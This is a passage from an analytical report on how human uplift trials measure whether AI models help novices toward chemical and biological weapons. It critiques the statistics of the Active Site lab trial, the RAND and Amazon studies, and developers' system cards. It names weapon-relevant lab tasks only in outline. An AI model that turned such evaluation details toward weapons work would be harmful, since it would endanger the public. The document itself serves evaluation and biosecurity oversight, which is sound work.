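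The SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI extensions cover medical AI. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, which cover details such as software versions and how people work with the system. Under SPIRIT-AI, a protocol should include a plan for model updates. Gipiškis and colleagues find the extensions a poor fit for uplift studies because both assume a medical setting and a treatment that stays the same. They also say that existing frameworks don't deal with control participants who use AI without permission.

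Meeting a reporting standard doesn't make a trial informative. Hong and colleagues state that their trial satisfies CONSORT 2025 but was underpowered.

### What STREAM covers

The scored criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, apply to benchmarks. Some of the criteria concern human participants, because developers often compare a model's score with that of human experts. Developers who do this must report how many experts took the test, their qualifications, how long they had and which resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also describe how they recruited the experts and what incentives the experts had. The model works alone in these comparisons, so the criteria do not cover random assignment, dropouts or AI use in a control arm. For uplift studies, STREAM has only preliminary guidance in an appendix.

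One of its benchmark criteria, which would suit an uplift trial well, requires developers to state which results would have led them to estimate a higher risk. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. In the sample text, a fictional developer has given five conditions to government institutes in the UK and the US, and meeting any three would raise the model's risk level.

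One of the five conditions, a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points, shows how hard such rules are to write. If 5% of novices succeed without AI, a rise to 34% would not meet the condition, although it is nearly a sevenfold increase. The wording also doesn't specify whether the estimate or the whole confidence interval has to reach 30 points. In a trial with 50 people per arm, the interval could easily extend 15 points either side of the estimate, so this choice could decide whether the condition is met.

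### Plans that cannot be public

Some plans contain dangerous details, such as a list of the steps toward a weapon that the team considers hardest. Others contain trade secrets or describe an unannounced model. The dangerous details are usually in the tasks, scoring rubric and prompts. The sample size, significance level, statistical test and exclusion rules would rarely help an attacker, so a team can publish those and restrict the rest. Active Site ran a trial that modeled the steps for making a virus, using only harmless materials. It had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks of publication. The board approved publication, and the registration appendix, analysis plan and code are public.

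A team that has to keep its plan secret for a while can put the registry record under embargo. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, which is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The team posts the hash before the trial and releases the file later, so that anyone can run the program on the file and check that the strings match. The file should include a long random code, because otherwise someone who knew most of the plan could guess the rest and test each guess against the hash.

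A hash proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one. A team could post hashes of five plans, each with a different primary outcome, and reveal only a plan whose outcome turned out to be significant. If the outcomes are independent and the AI system has no effect, the team would still find at least one significant outcome 23% of the time. Requiring a single public entry for each trial, opened before recruitment and containing the hash, solves this problem, although nobody can force the team to release the file.

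Vaccaro and colleagues propose a restricted registry for such cases. National AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, would store the plans securely, give approved auditors access and review the methods before data collection begins. The review may be the most valuable part because, unlike an embargo or a hash, it could catch an impossible threshold or a trial that is far too small in time to fix it.

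| Arrangement | What outsiders can check before the results | What they can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoed record | Usually nothing | The whole plan and its date, once the embargo ends |
| Hash in a public entry | That the trial exists and that the team had a plan by a certain date | The whole plan, if the team releases the file |
| Restricted registry | Whatever the institute publishes, such as the trial's date and sponsor | The institute's statement on whether the analysis followed the plan |

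With a restricted registry, the public has to trust the institute. People would have more reason to do so if the institute published a numbered list of all registered trials, with the date of each plan and whether the trial had finished. Readers of a developer's safety report could then ask about trial 7 if the report covered only trials 6 and 8. The list would still omit any trial that a developer never registered, unless registration were a condition for using the results in a safety decision.

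## From plan to result in the Active Site laboratory trial

Active Site calculated its sample size, registered its primary outcome before the trial began, and wrote its analysis code before unblinding. The trial still did not clearly show whether AI helps novices finish the work.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions. Hong and colleagues gave 76 of them access to the internet alone and 77 access to the internet and the leading mid-2025 AI models. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They began with a pipetting test, then worked on the three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) and a final task, measuring RNA. They could attempt each task as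 often as they liked.

Five people in the control arm and four in the AI arm completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to 2.6 times the control arm's rate. The risk difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The team had planned to detect a gain of 21.6 points, and the trial is good evidence against an effect of that size. But it doesn't rule out a doubling of the control arm's 6.6% success rate, because a gain of 6.6 points is inside the interval.

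### Why so few people finished

The team planned for 90% power, but the success rates it assumed were far too high for two of the three core tasks.

| Task | Internet only, planned | Internet only, observed | With AI, planned | With AI, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% (42 people) | 58% | 69% (53 people) |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% (14) | 85.5% | 16% (12) |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 12% (9) | 63% | 18% (14) |
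| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% (5) | 40.4% | 5.2% (4) |

The planned success rate for growing cells without AI was almost exactly right, but Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that the control arm did much better at this task than anticipated. They may mean better than experts expected, rather than better than the rate in their own calculation.

The order of the tasks probably made virus production harder, since participants first had to succeed at growing cells. The median time to grow them was 45 days in the control arm and 31 in the AI arm, and the team followed participants for about 53 days. Many people in the control arm therefore had about a week left to produce a virus, or never reached that step. The AI arm's lead in virus production (14 people to 9) may partly reflect its earlier start.

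In the AI arm, participants did better on most of the individual tasks but not at completing all three. Active Site's public summary of the trial explains this by arguing that the chance of finishing all three is the product of the chances for each, and that with so few finishers, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Multiplying the chances assumes that success on one task is independent of success on the others. Under that assumption, the observed rates predict two or three finishers across both arms, but there were nine. Success was concentrated in a few capable people, so the main result depended heavily on which arm those people happened to be in.

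### Power calculated after the trial

Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the control arm's actual success rate. They report 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. These figures are close to the power of the z-test in the original plan, which is about 35% and 69%. The team actually used Fisher's exact test, and its power is lower:

| Odds ratio | Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Published power | Power of Fisher's test |
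|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6% | 12.3% | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 17.4% | 73% | 59% |

Anyone can check the last column with the method used for the 40-person trial. With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm needed at least 13. To have the planned 90% power, the trial would have needed a true success rate of about 25% with AI.

This calculation explains why the lack of a significant result is such weak evidence about moderate effects, and it is useful for planning another trial. But it can't show whether AI helped, and it is less precise than it looks because the base rate comes from only five successes. The power to detect an odds ratio of 3 was about 27% if the true base rate was 3%, and roughly 80% if it was 14%. The confidence interval is a better guide to which effects remain plausible because it uses the results from both arms.

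Hong and colleagues avoided a worse practice, which is to calculate power for the effect the trial observed. That calculation only restates the p-value. A result that just reaches significance always has a calculated power of about 50%, and in any trial where the AI arm did worse, the calculated power to detect an improvement is below the significance level. Power calculated after a trial is informative only for an effect chosen independently of the result, such as the smallest uplift of concern.

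### Four changes to the plan

Hong and colleagues disclose four changes to the tasks and the main test.

| Change | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| A looser pass mark in the pipetting test for moving on to later tasks | Day 2 | Few people were passing |
| Minimum DNA yield for the cloning milestone reduced from 5 to 1 micrograms | Before anyone submitted a DNA sample | The limited capacity of the purification kit |
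| Pass mark for virus production reduced to a fifth of its original level | After the trial, before unblinding | Participants had only small volumes of DNA to work with |
| Fisher's exact test instead of a z-test | After the trial began, before unblinding | Few people succeeded |

The investigators and analysts did not know who was in which arm when they made these changes.

The first change may have slightly reduced the apparent benefit of AI. People in the AI arm met the full pipetting standard about a day sooner than people in the control arm, so the original rule would have held back the control arm for longer. But a day matters little in an eight-week trial, and without the change fewer people in either arm would have had time for the core tasks. The change in DNA yield is even less worrying because it was made before there were any samples whose results could have influenced it.

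The lower pass mark for virus production deserves the most scrutiny because it changed the primary outcome after all the samples were in. Hidden assignments made it difficult to choose a mark that favored one arm. The change also can't have concealed a significant uplift in the primary outcome. The original mark was stricter, so it could only have removed successes, and even if it had removed all five in the control arm and none of the four in the AI arm, the p-value would have been 0.062. The change could have affected the separate result for virus production, where there were 23 successes. The paper reports results only for the lower mark, and it would have been better to report both.

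Only the switch from the z-test to Fisher's test visibly changed a p-value. The primary outcome is not close to significant under either test. For growing cells, Fisher's test gives 0.059 and the z-test gives 0.042, so the switch made this result non-significant. (Some software applies a correction to the z-test by default, which brings the p-value back to 0.059.) The team switched because few people succeeded, but 95 people succeeded at growing cells, enough for the z-test to work well. If the change favored any conclusion, it was that AI had no effect, but the team made it before unblinding, so there is little reason to suspect that this was the purpose.

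### The results that could have become the headline

Without a registered primary outcome, the team could easily have defended a more exciting title saying that chatbots teach novices to grow human cells. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the AI arm did significantly better at growing cells (p = 0.025). Among all participants, the AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. A developer looking for reassurance could have chosen DNA assembly, where the control arm did slightly better. The registration made both choices hard to justify, and the abstract reports the non-significant primary result first.

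The result for growing cells still deserves some weight. The p-values of 0.059 and 0.025 come from almost the same data. The second analysis leaves out 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm. Only two of those left out of each arm had succeeded, so removing them increases the gap from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points. The analysis of everyone is the safer of the two, though neither result would be statistically significant after a correction for four tasks.

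The gain in speed comes from an analysis that the team specified before unblinding but labeled exploratory. It compares average time to success, counting people who never succeeded as taking the whole follow-up period, and gives a p-value of 0.02. The team specified five such comparisons, so a strict correction would require a threshold of 0.01. Speed is also not independent evidence, because people who succeed sooner are more likely to succeed before the trial ends. These results make it likely that AI helped with growing cells, and a future trial could reasonably make this a primary outcome.

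### The pooled estimate of 1.42

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible effects and updates it with the data. The model treats the tasks as related, so it pulls the estimate for each one toward the average, particularly when the data are sparse. It also accounts for differences in skill between people. For a "typical" task of this kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is in that range and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

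The team compared four versions of the model and kept the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. They chose it after unblinding, which is usually a warning sign, but the criterion does not favor a large AI effect, and the four versions gave similar pooled estimates. Pooling the tasks matters more. It means that results from the pipetting test and the RNA task affect the estimate, though neither was part of the primary outcome. Five tasks are also very few for estimating how much the effect of AI varies between tasks, which the model has to do to predict the effect on a sixth.

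The intervals for the pooled estimate and the primary outcome happen to have the same upper limit, 2.62, but the pooled estimate describes success on a single typical task, while the primary outcome is completing three. If AI multiplied success on each of three independent tasks by 1.42, it would multiply the share of people completing all three by 2.9. The increase would be smaller if the same people tended to succeed at every task, as they did in this trial, but a limit on the effect per task is still not a limit on the effect on completing all three. The pooled estimate is a reasonable starting guess for planning another trial, but it is weak evidence of uplift because an effect of zero is well within its interval.

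### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps, such as requesting materials or producing a correct sample, all from the four tasks after the pipetting test. The AI arm was ahead on all but one. If each step were a separate coin flip, the AI arm would be ahead on 21 or more in about one in 180,000 trials.

The steps are far from independent, because anyone who completes the last step of a task has also completed the earlier ones, and the same 153 people appear in all four tasks. If random assignment happened to put a few more persistent people in the AI arm, that arm would tend to be ahead almost everywhere. The team's own analysis of the steps is more realistic because it treats each person's furthest step as one result per task. It estimates the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. These four probabilities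 can't be multiplied together, because they also come from the same participants.

The count also depends on the thresholds the team chose. For virus production, the registered milestone required more than 25% of the cells to have taken up the DNA. Ten people in each arm reached it, so the AI arm, which was slightly larger, had a slightly lower success rate. The later list of steps used a threshold of 5%, and by that measure the AI arm was ahead.

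One step also measured less than its name suggests. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as requesting the correct materials for DNA assembly. Rodriguez and colleagues checked laboratory notebooks and found that many had requested several DNA fragments, only some of which were correct. In their last attempts, 33 people used the right fragments, and 29 of those also used the right method. Whether the AI arm was really ahead at this step depends on how many control participants did the same.

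Of the three secondary findings, the cell-growth result deserves the most weight because the team named the outcome in advance and measured it objectively. The pooled estimate comes next. The step count is the most striking finding but the least informative. In a future trial, researchers could learn a good deal from steps if they registered a few well-separated ones.

### How different readers summed up the trial

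The abstract concludes that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory work but were associated with a modest benefit. The data support the first claim only if a doubling would not count as substantial. The discussion is more careful, stating that the trial was underpowered and that its result should not be used to estimate the worst that current models could do.

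In its summary, Active Site expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is fair if "large" means about the size of the planned effect. But just after comparing the completion rates of 5% and 7%, the summary gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the uplift. That range comes from the pooled model. The registered comparison has a much wider interval, 0.24 to 2.62, which the summary leaves out. In the summary, the AI arm is also ahead at 16 of 17 steps, whereas the paper reports 21 of 22.

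The estimate of about 1.4 refers to success on whole tasks, but *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes it as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement". The commentary contrasts the trial with the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues and concludes that AI is removing the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It suggests next testing whether novices can use AI to design an experiment for trained staff or robots to carry out, since this would remove most of the physical barriers.

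Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in his essay for METR that the result is very informative because it surprised most experts and established how well novices do without AI. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of their forecasters again after telling them the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small reduction seems right for people who had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but anyone who had expected a modest effect has much less reason to be reassured by the trial.

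The main disagreement is about why AI did not help more. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing or watching rather than reading. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which supports this explanation. The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues note that 12 of the 29 people (41%) who used a workable approach to DNA assembly succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56 people counted in the original analysis. They caution that the people who chose an unworkable approach might have failed at the laboratory work anyway. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on inexperience to keep people from misusing biology, since the simplest route requires only basic laboratory skills. The control arm's results partly support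 this view, because 42 of 76 novices learned to grow human cells in eight weeks without a teacher and, with few exceptions, without AI.

If bad advice was the main obstacle, newer models should produce more uplift on the same tasks, but better text will help less if the obstacle was hands-on skill. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help to decide between these explanations. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the work, but no results from a successor trial appear to have been published by early December 2026.

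The sample size of a repeat trial would matter as much as the models it tested. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of what a future trial might find. With the same number of people and the same base rate, a repeat would have about 80% power to detect that gain, but it would fail to detect a doubling of the base rate about three times out of four.

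## Showing that uplift is small

Suppose a developer gives an AI system to 20 novices, compares them with 20 novices who have only the internet, finds no significant difference, and reports that the system is safe. If the system had raised the success rate from 6.6% to 16.6%, a one-sided Fisher's test would still have found no significant difference about nine times out of ten. With five people per arm, the test would almost certainly have found none. If a non-significant result counts as evidence of safety, a developer can therefore make that result more likely by running a smaller trial.

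In an ordinary test, researchers assume that the AI system has no effect and reject that assumption only if the data strongly contradict it, which data from few participants rarely do. To show that uplift is small, researchers have to start by assuming that the system is dangerous and collect enough data to reject that assumption.

### Reversing the burden of proof

The team first chooses a limit, which should be the smallest uplift of concern. It then assumes that the true uplift is at least that large. It rejects this assumption only if a result as low as the observed one would occur at most 5% of the time when the true uplift equals the limit. In practice, the team calculates a 90% confidence interval for the uplift and checks whether the upper end is below the limit.

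Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test, because they use it to show that a new drug is not worse than an old one by more than a tolerable margin. In an uplift study, the team instead tries to show that the AI arm is not better than the control arm by more than the limit.

An equivalence test adds a second limit on the other side. The usual method, two one-sided tests, requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between the two limits. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for non-significant results, with policy-relevant limits set beforehand. These tests suit research on whether AI changes performance at all. For a decision about misuse, the upper limit alone is enough, since a model that makes attackers less effective would fail an equivalence test without being dangerous.

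The table shows how the two kinds of test combine when the limit is a gain of 5 percentage points.

| 90% interval for the uplift | Significant uplift? | Uplift of 5 points ruled out? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 points | No | Yes | Any uplift is below the limit |
| 1 to 4 points | Yes | Yes | AI helps, but by less than the limit |
| −4 to 12 points | No | No | Inconclusive |
| 2 to 11 points | Yes | No | AI helps, perhaps by more than the limit |
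| 6 to 14 points | Yes | No | AI helps by more than the limit |

If a report states only whether each result is statistically significant, the first and third rows look the same, even though the third is compatible with a gain of more than twice the limit. The second row would also look worse than the third.

### How many people it takes

If the true success rate is p in both arms and the limit is δ, the number of people per arm is approximately

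n = (zα + zβ)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

For a one-sided level of 0.05 and 90% power, (1.645 + 1.282)² is about 8.56. At the Active Site control arm's rate of 6.6%, 2p(1 − p) is 0.123. Ruling out a rise of 10 percentage points therefore takes 8.56 × 0.123 / 0.01, or about 106 people per arm. Ruling out a rise of 5 points takes about 422 per arm.

These figures are slightly too low. The formula uses the variance for two arms that both succeed 6.6% of the time, but the hypothesis being tested is that the AI arm does better, in which case the variance would be larger. The Farrington–Manning method accounts for this and gives about 124 and 446. An equivalence test with the same error rates needs about a quarter more people than the formula gives, because it has to rule out a difference beyond the margin in either direction.

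| Base rate | To rule out 10 points | To rule out 5 points | To rule out a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50 per arm | 200 per arm | 554 per arm |
| 6.6% | 106 | 422 | 243 |
| 20% | 275 | 1,097 | 69 |

A low base rate makes it cheaper to rule out a rise of 5 points, but that is a weaker claim than it seems. At a base rate of 3%, a system that raised success to 7.9% would be within the limit, although it would have multiplied the number of successful novices by 2.6. (The entries that involve very few successes are rough, and a team should check them by simulation.)

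These numbers all assume that the AI system has no effect, which is unlikely for a useful product. Suppose it raises success from 6.6% to 8.6% and the limit is 5 percentage points. The uplift is well within the limit, but a trial with 422 people per arm would have only a 50% chance of showing that. For 90% power, the team would need about 1,335 per arm. A team that expects a small uplift should base its sample size on that uplift, or it may fail to clear a harmless model.

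A team may also want good power to detect a dangerous uplift. With 106 people per arm, the power to detect a rise from 6.6% to 16.6% is about 74%, and raising it to 90% takes 174 per arm. It makes sense to calculate the sample size for each goal and recruit the larger number.

### Who should set the limit, and when

The limit has to be set before the first participant starts. The Active Site trial had no registered limit, and its 90% interval for the risk difference ends at about 5.4 percentage points. Once the results were in, a developer could have passed by proposing a limit of 6, and a critic could have failed the same result by proposing 5.

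In drug trials, the company usually proposes the margin and the regulator decides whether it is acceptable. A similar division would suit studies of dangerous capabilities. The developer knows the model and the task, so it can propose the margin, but a government institute or another independent body should make the final decision, for the same reason that someone outside the company should agree to the error rates. The restricted registry that Vaccaro and colleagues propose would be a natural place to do this.

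The limit also needs a rule for when the base rate differs from what was expected. A limit of 10 percentage points allows a base rate of 20% to rise by half, but it allows a base rate of 6.6% to rise to about 2.5 times its size. A plan could require that the uplift be below 10 points and also less than a doubling, or it could state how the limit changes if the control arm does much worse than expected.

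Developers often describe uplift without stating a limit. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic called the model's uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons "limited", while acknowledging uncertainty. Without the kind of condition that *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state, readers can't tell what would have counted as more than limited.

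### Sloppy trials look safer

Mistakes that shrink the difference between the arms make it harder for researchers to claim an effect in an ordinary trial, but easier to claim safety in a non-inferiority test.

Suppose an AI system raises the success rate from 5% to 17%, and the limit on acceptable uplift is 10 points. A clean trial with 400 people per arm would wrongly show uplift below the limit less than 1% of the time. But if half the control arm secretly uses a chatbot and does as well as the AI arm, the control rate rises to 11% and the difference falls to 6 points. The trial would then wrongly show uplift below the limit about half the time. Dropouts who count as failures, noisy grading and participants who ignore the AI system also shrink the measured difference.

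Medical statisticians therefore usually want a non-inferiority result to hold both for everyone who was randomized and for the people who followed the protocol. The second analysis can be biased too, but if the two disagree, the team shouldn't claim that uplift is small.

A trial can also appear to show that uplift is small because nobody can do the task. If all 200 people in each arm fail, the confidence interval for uplift is narrow, includes zero and falls within any reasonable limit, whatever the model can do. Researchers therefore need to show that the trial could have detected uplift, a property that drug researchers call assay sensitivity. One way is to add a small third arm that gets help known to work, such as an expert tutor. If the tutored arm does no better than the control arm, the task can't show whether the AI system is safe.

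### RAND's exercise with 15 teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, found no significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the results are out of date, but people still often draw reassuring conclusions from null results.

Each team of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility, and the main measure combined the two scores. The p-value of 0.64 comes from only 12 of the 15 teams. Four of these had the internet alone, and eight also had a model. The other three teams had a model too, but their backgrounds differed from the rest.

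The average score was 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one. The published scores of the 12 teams give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −1.25 to +0.80 points. The comparison had 80% power only for a rise of about 1.4 points, from 3.5 to 4.9. On the experts' scale, a plan that scores 3 has significant flaws and needs substantial revision, while one that scores 5 has several modest flaws. The study would have missed a rise of one point about half the time.

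The report's first key finding was nevertheless that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond their capability frontier as assistive tools". Mouton and colleagues had other evidence for this, including transcripts and the fact that no plan received a satisfactory score. But low scores in both groups show only that the teams failed to write workable plans, not how much the models helped them. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to the internet, so its result reflects its safeguards as well as its knowledge.

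Differences between teams seem to have mattered more than access to a model. The two teams with little experience of biology or language models came last and third from last of the 15, and a team of language model specialists came first. (Fewer experts graded that team's plan, and it was not included in a group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.) Mouton and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested using more teams with more uniform skills. Walsh warned readers not to treat the null results from either RAND or OpenAI's 2024 study as conclusive.

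If the limit had been an uplift of 0.8 points, a tenth of the scale's range, a trial would have needed about 22 teams per arm, or 132 people in total, to rule out an uplift that large with 90% power. Together, they could have spent more than 10,000 hours on the exercise.

### Amazon's rule for material uplift

Amazon's 2026 trial, by Gupta and colleagues, was far larger and had three groups in each weapon domain. The first group wrote plans without the model, then revised them with it on a second day. Another group only wrote plans without the model, and the third only wrote plans with it. For plans written from scratch, the researchers compared the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. For revised plans, they compared the first group's original plans with its revisions.

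| Domain | New plans, with and without the model | Plans revised with the model | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 and 92 | 45 | No |
| Biological | 49 and 90 | 45 | No |
| Radiological | 35 and 85 | 43 | Yes |
| Nuclear | 46 and 89 | 45 | No |

The group sizes in the paper add up to 531, four more than the 527 usable participants it reports. The paper describes the trial as randomized and says the team tried to balance the groups by experience with language models, but it doesn't explain how the random assignment worked.

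The rule for material uplift required a gain to pass a corrected significance test and reach 10% of a measure's range, for both new and revised plans. The researchers used rank-based tests, which don't assume that scores follow a bell curve. They say they set the criteria in advance, but they cite no public registration, so outsiders can't check this. They also report no power calculation or confidence intervals, and they don't explain why they chose 10%.

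They also do not give the number of tests in the correction. Experts rated each stage of a plan on five measures and the whole plan on four, so a domain could easily have 30 tests. With 30 tests and a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, a true gain of exactly 10 points on one measure would reach significance for new chemical plans only about a third of the time. The other measures offer more chances to find uplift, but the requirement for a gain on revised plans removes some of them. "No material uplift" therefore means only that the results did not meet a demanding standard of proof, not that the team showed the uplift to be below 10% of the range.

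On some measures, the model could not have met the standard of a 10-point increase. Technical experts estimated that the biological plans people wrote or revised with the model had an average chance of success of 7% on one whole-plan measure and under 3% on another. The chance without the model can't be below zero, so the model added less than 10 points on both measures, even if it multiplied each chance tenfold.

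The comparison for revised plans has the opposite bias. Nobody came back for a second day to revise a plan without the model, so any improvement might partly be due to the extra four hours of work. This makes a finding of uplift less certain, but it would make a finding of no uplift more convincing.

The trial was probably large enough for a non-inferiority test. With the same assumed standard deviation, the comparison of new chemical plans had about an 86% chance of ruling out a 10-point gain on any one measure if the model had no effect. Multiple measures also need different treatment in this kind of test. A team that claims uplift is small only when every measure passes needs no Bonferroni correction, because a measure with a dangerous gain has at most a 5% chance of passing. This rule lowers power, since a chance failure on one measure is enough to block the claim.

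The paper doesn't report how many people were in the retest that cleared the model after Amazon changed it. A smaller retest would be more likely to clear the model even if the changes had done nothing, because it would have less power to detect the same uplift.

### Uplift trials in system cards

Developers usually publish their safety evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Few of these have contained uplift trials. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and lists only one such trial, Anthropic's planning trial.

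That trial found ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. Both were below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but they were very uncertain. If scores had a standard deviation of 25 points and each group had nine people, the 95% interval would run from about 1.3 to 5.1 for Opus 4 and from about 0.8 to 3.6 for Sonnet 4. Neither result could have ruled out a ratio above 2.8. Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for Opus 4 anyway, in effect assuming that the model needed them until shown otherwise.

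Anthropic included two more uplift trials in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a digest of the card, average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Participants with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Opus 4.6. The highest average score was about 2.5 times the control group's, which suggests a large uplift. The number of critical failures might still be reassuring, but only if someone had decided in advance how many would make a protocol harmless.

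Later cards rely more on other tests. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. The card mentions uplift trials among its methods, but the human results it describes come from expert ratings and a planning exercise, neither of which had an internet-only control arm.

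Experts rated the model on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. A 95% confidence interval from these three ratings covers the entire scale. MCNAIR estimated that the human evaluations might involve fewer than ten experts in total. It agreed that the model probably did not cross Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called for more experts and an assessment by an outside organization.

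In the planning exercise, five biologists each worked with an expert in language models on how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease, and graders could not reliably tell those teams' work from the others'. Anthropic concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise. That may be right, but there are only ten ways to choose two teams out of five, so the one-sided p-value would have been 0.10 even if both specialist teams had beaten all three of the others. An error here would overstate how much AI helped people, but the reasoning is the same as when a developer takes a non-significant result as evidence of safety.

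Anthropic treats its two biological thresholds differently. For known weapons, it says it can't be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold, so it applies the safeguards as if the model did. A reversed burden of proof should work this way when the evidence is inconclusive. For novel weapons, Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold because of weaknesses that experts observed, though it also restricted access to some of the model's biology capabilities.

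### Small steps from one model to the next

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5 largely by comparison with an earlier model. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the biological and chemical tests. The card for Mythos 5.1 had described modest gains over Mythos 5.

Drug researchers call a similar problem biocreep. If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last, a series of successful non-inferiority trials can end with a drug that is much worse than the first. With AI, small increases in uplift can add up in the same way. If five successive models each add 4 points of uplift and the limit for each comparison is 5 points, all five pass, but the last provides 20 points more uplift than the model that preceded the series. Repeating the comparison with an internet-only arm from time to time would reveal the total uplift.

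*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises a similar worry about the successor to Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz agreed that the new model did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but asked what result would have crossed it, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so.

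These opinions are a poor substitute for a control arm. The developers in METR's 2025 study believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Participants who have just relied on a model for 16 hours may also find it hard to imagine how they would have managed on their own. A control arm of 16 similar people would have shown how many could finish without the model.

### Questions to ask of a report

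| Question | A failure that it would catch |
|---|---|
| Did anyone attempt the task without AI? | The exercises for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 relied on experts' and participants' opinions of how much the model helped |
| How many people or teams were in the comparison behind the p-value? | RAND had 15 teams, but its p-value came from 12, only four of them without a model |
| How large an uplift is still compatible with the data? | Amazon reported which results passed its rule, but no confidence intervals |
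| Who set the limit, and can outsiders check when? | Amazon set its own criteria and cited no public registration |
| Could the outcome have reached the limit? | Two of Amazon's measures for biological plans were too low for a 10-point gain |
| Did the safeguards stop people from using the model fully? | One of RAND's two models refused many detailed questions |
| Did a correction for multiple tests make it easier to claim safety? | OpenAI's 2024 study spread its significance level across 50 comparisons |
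| Was the comparison with no AI, or with the previous model? | Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 largely by its modest differences from Mythos 5.1 |
| Was the retest as large as the original trial? | Amazon gave no sample size for the retest that cleared its model |
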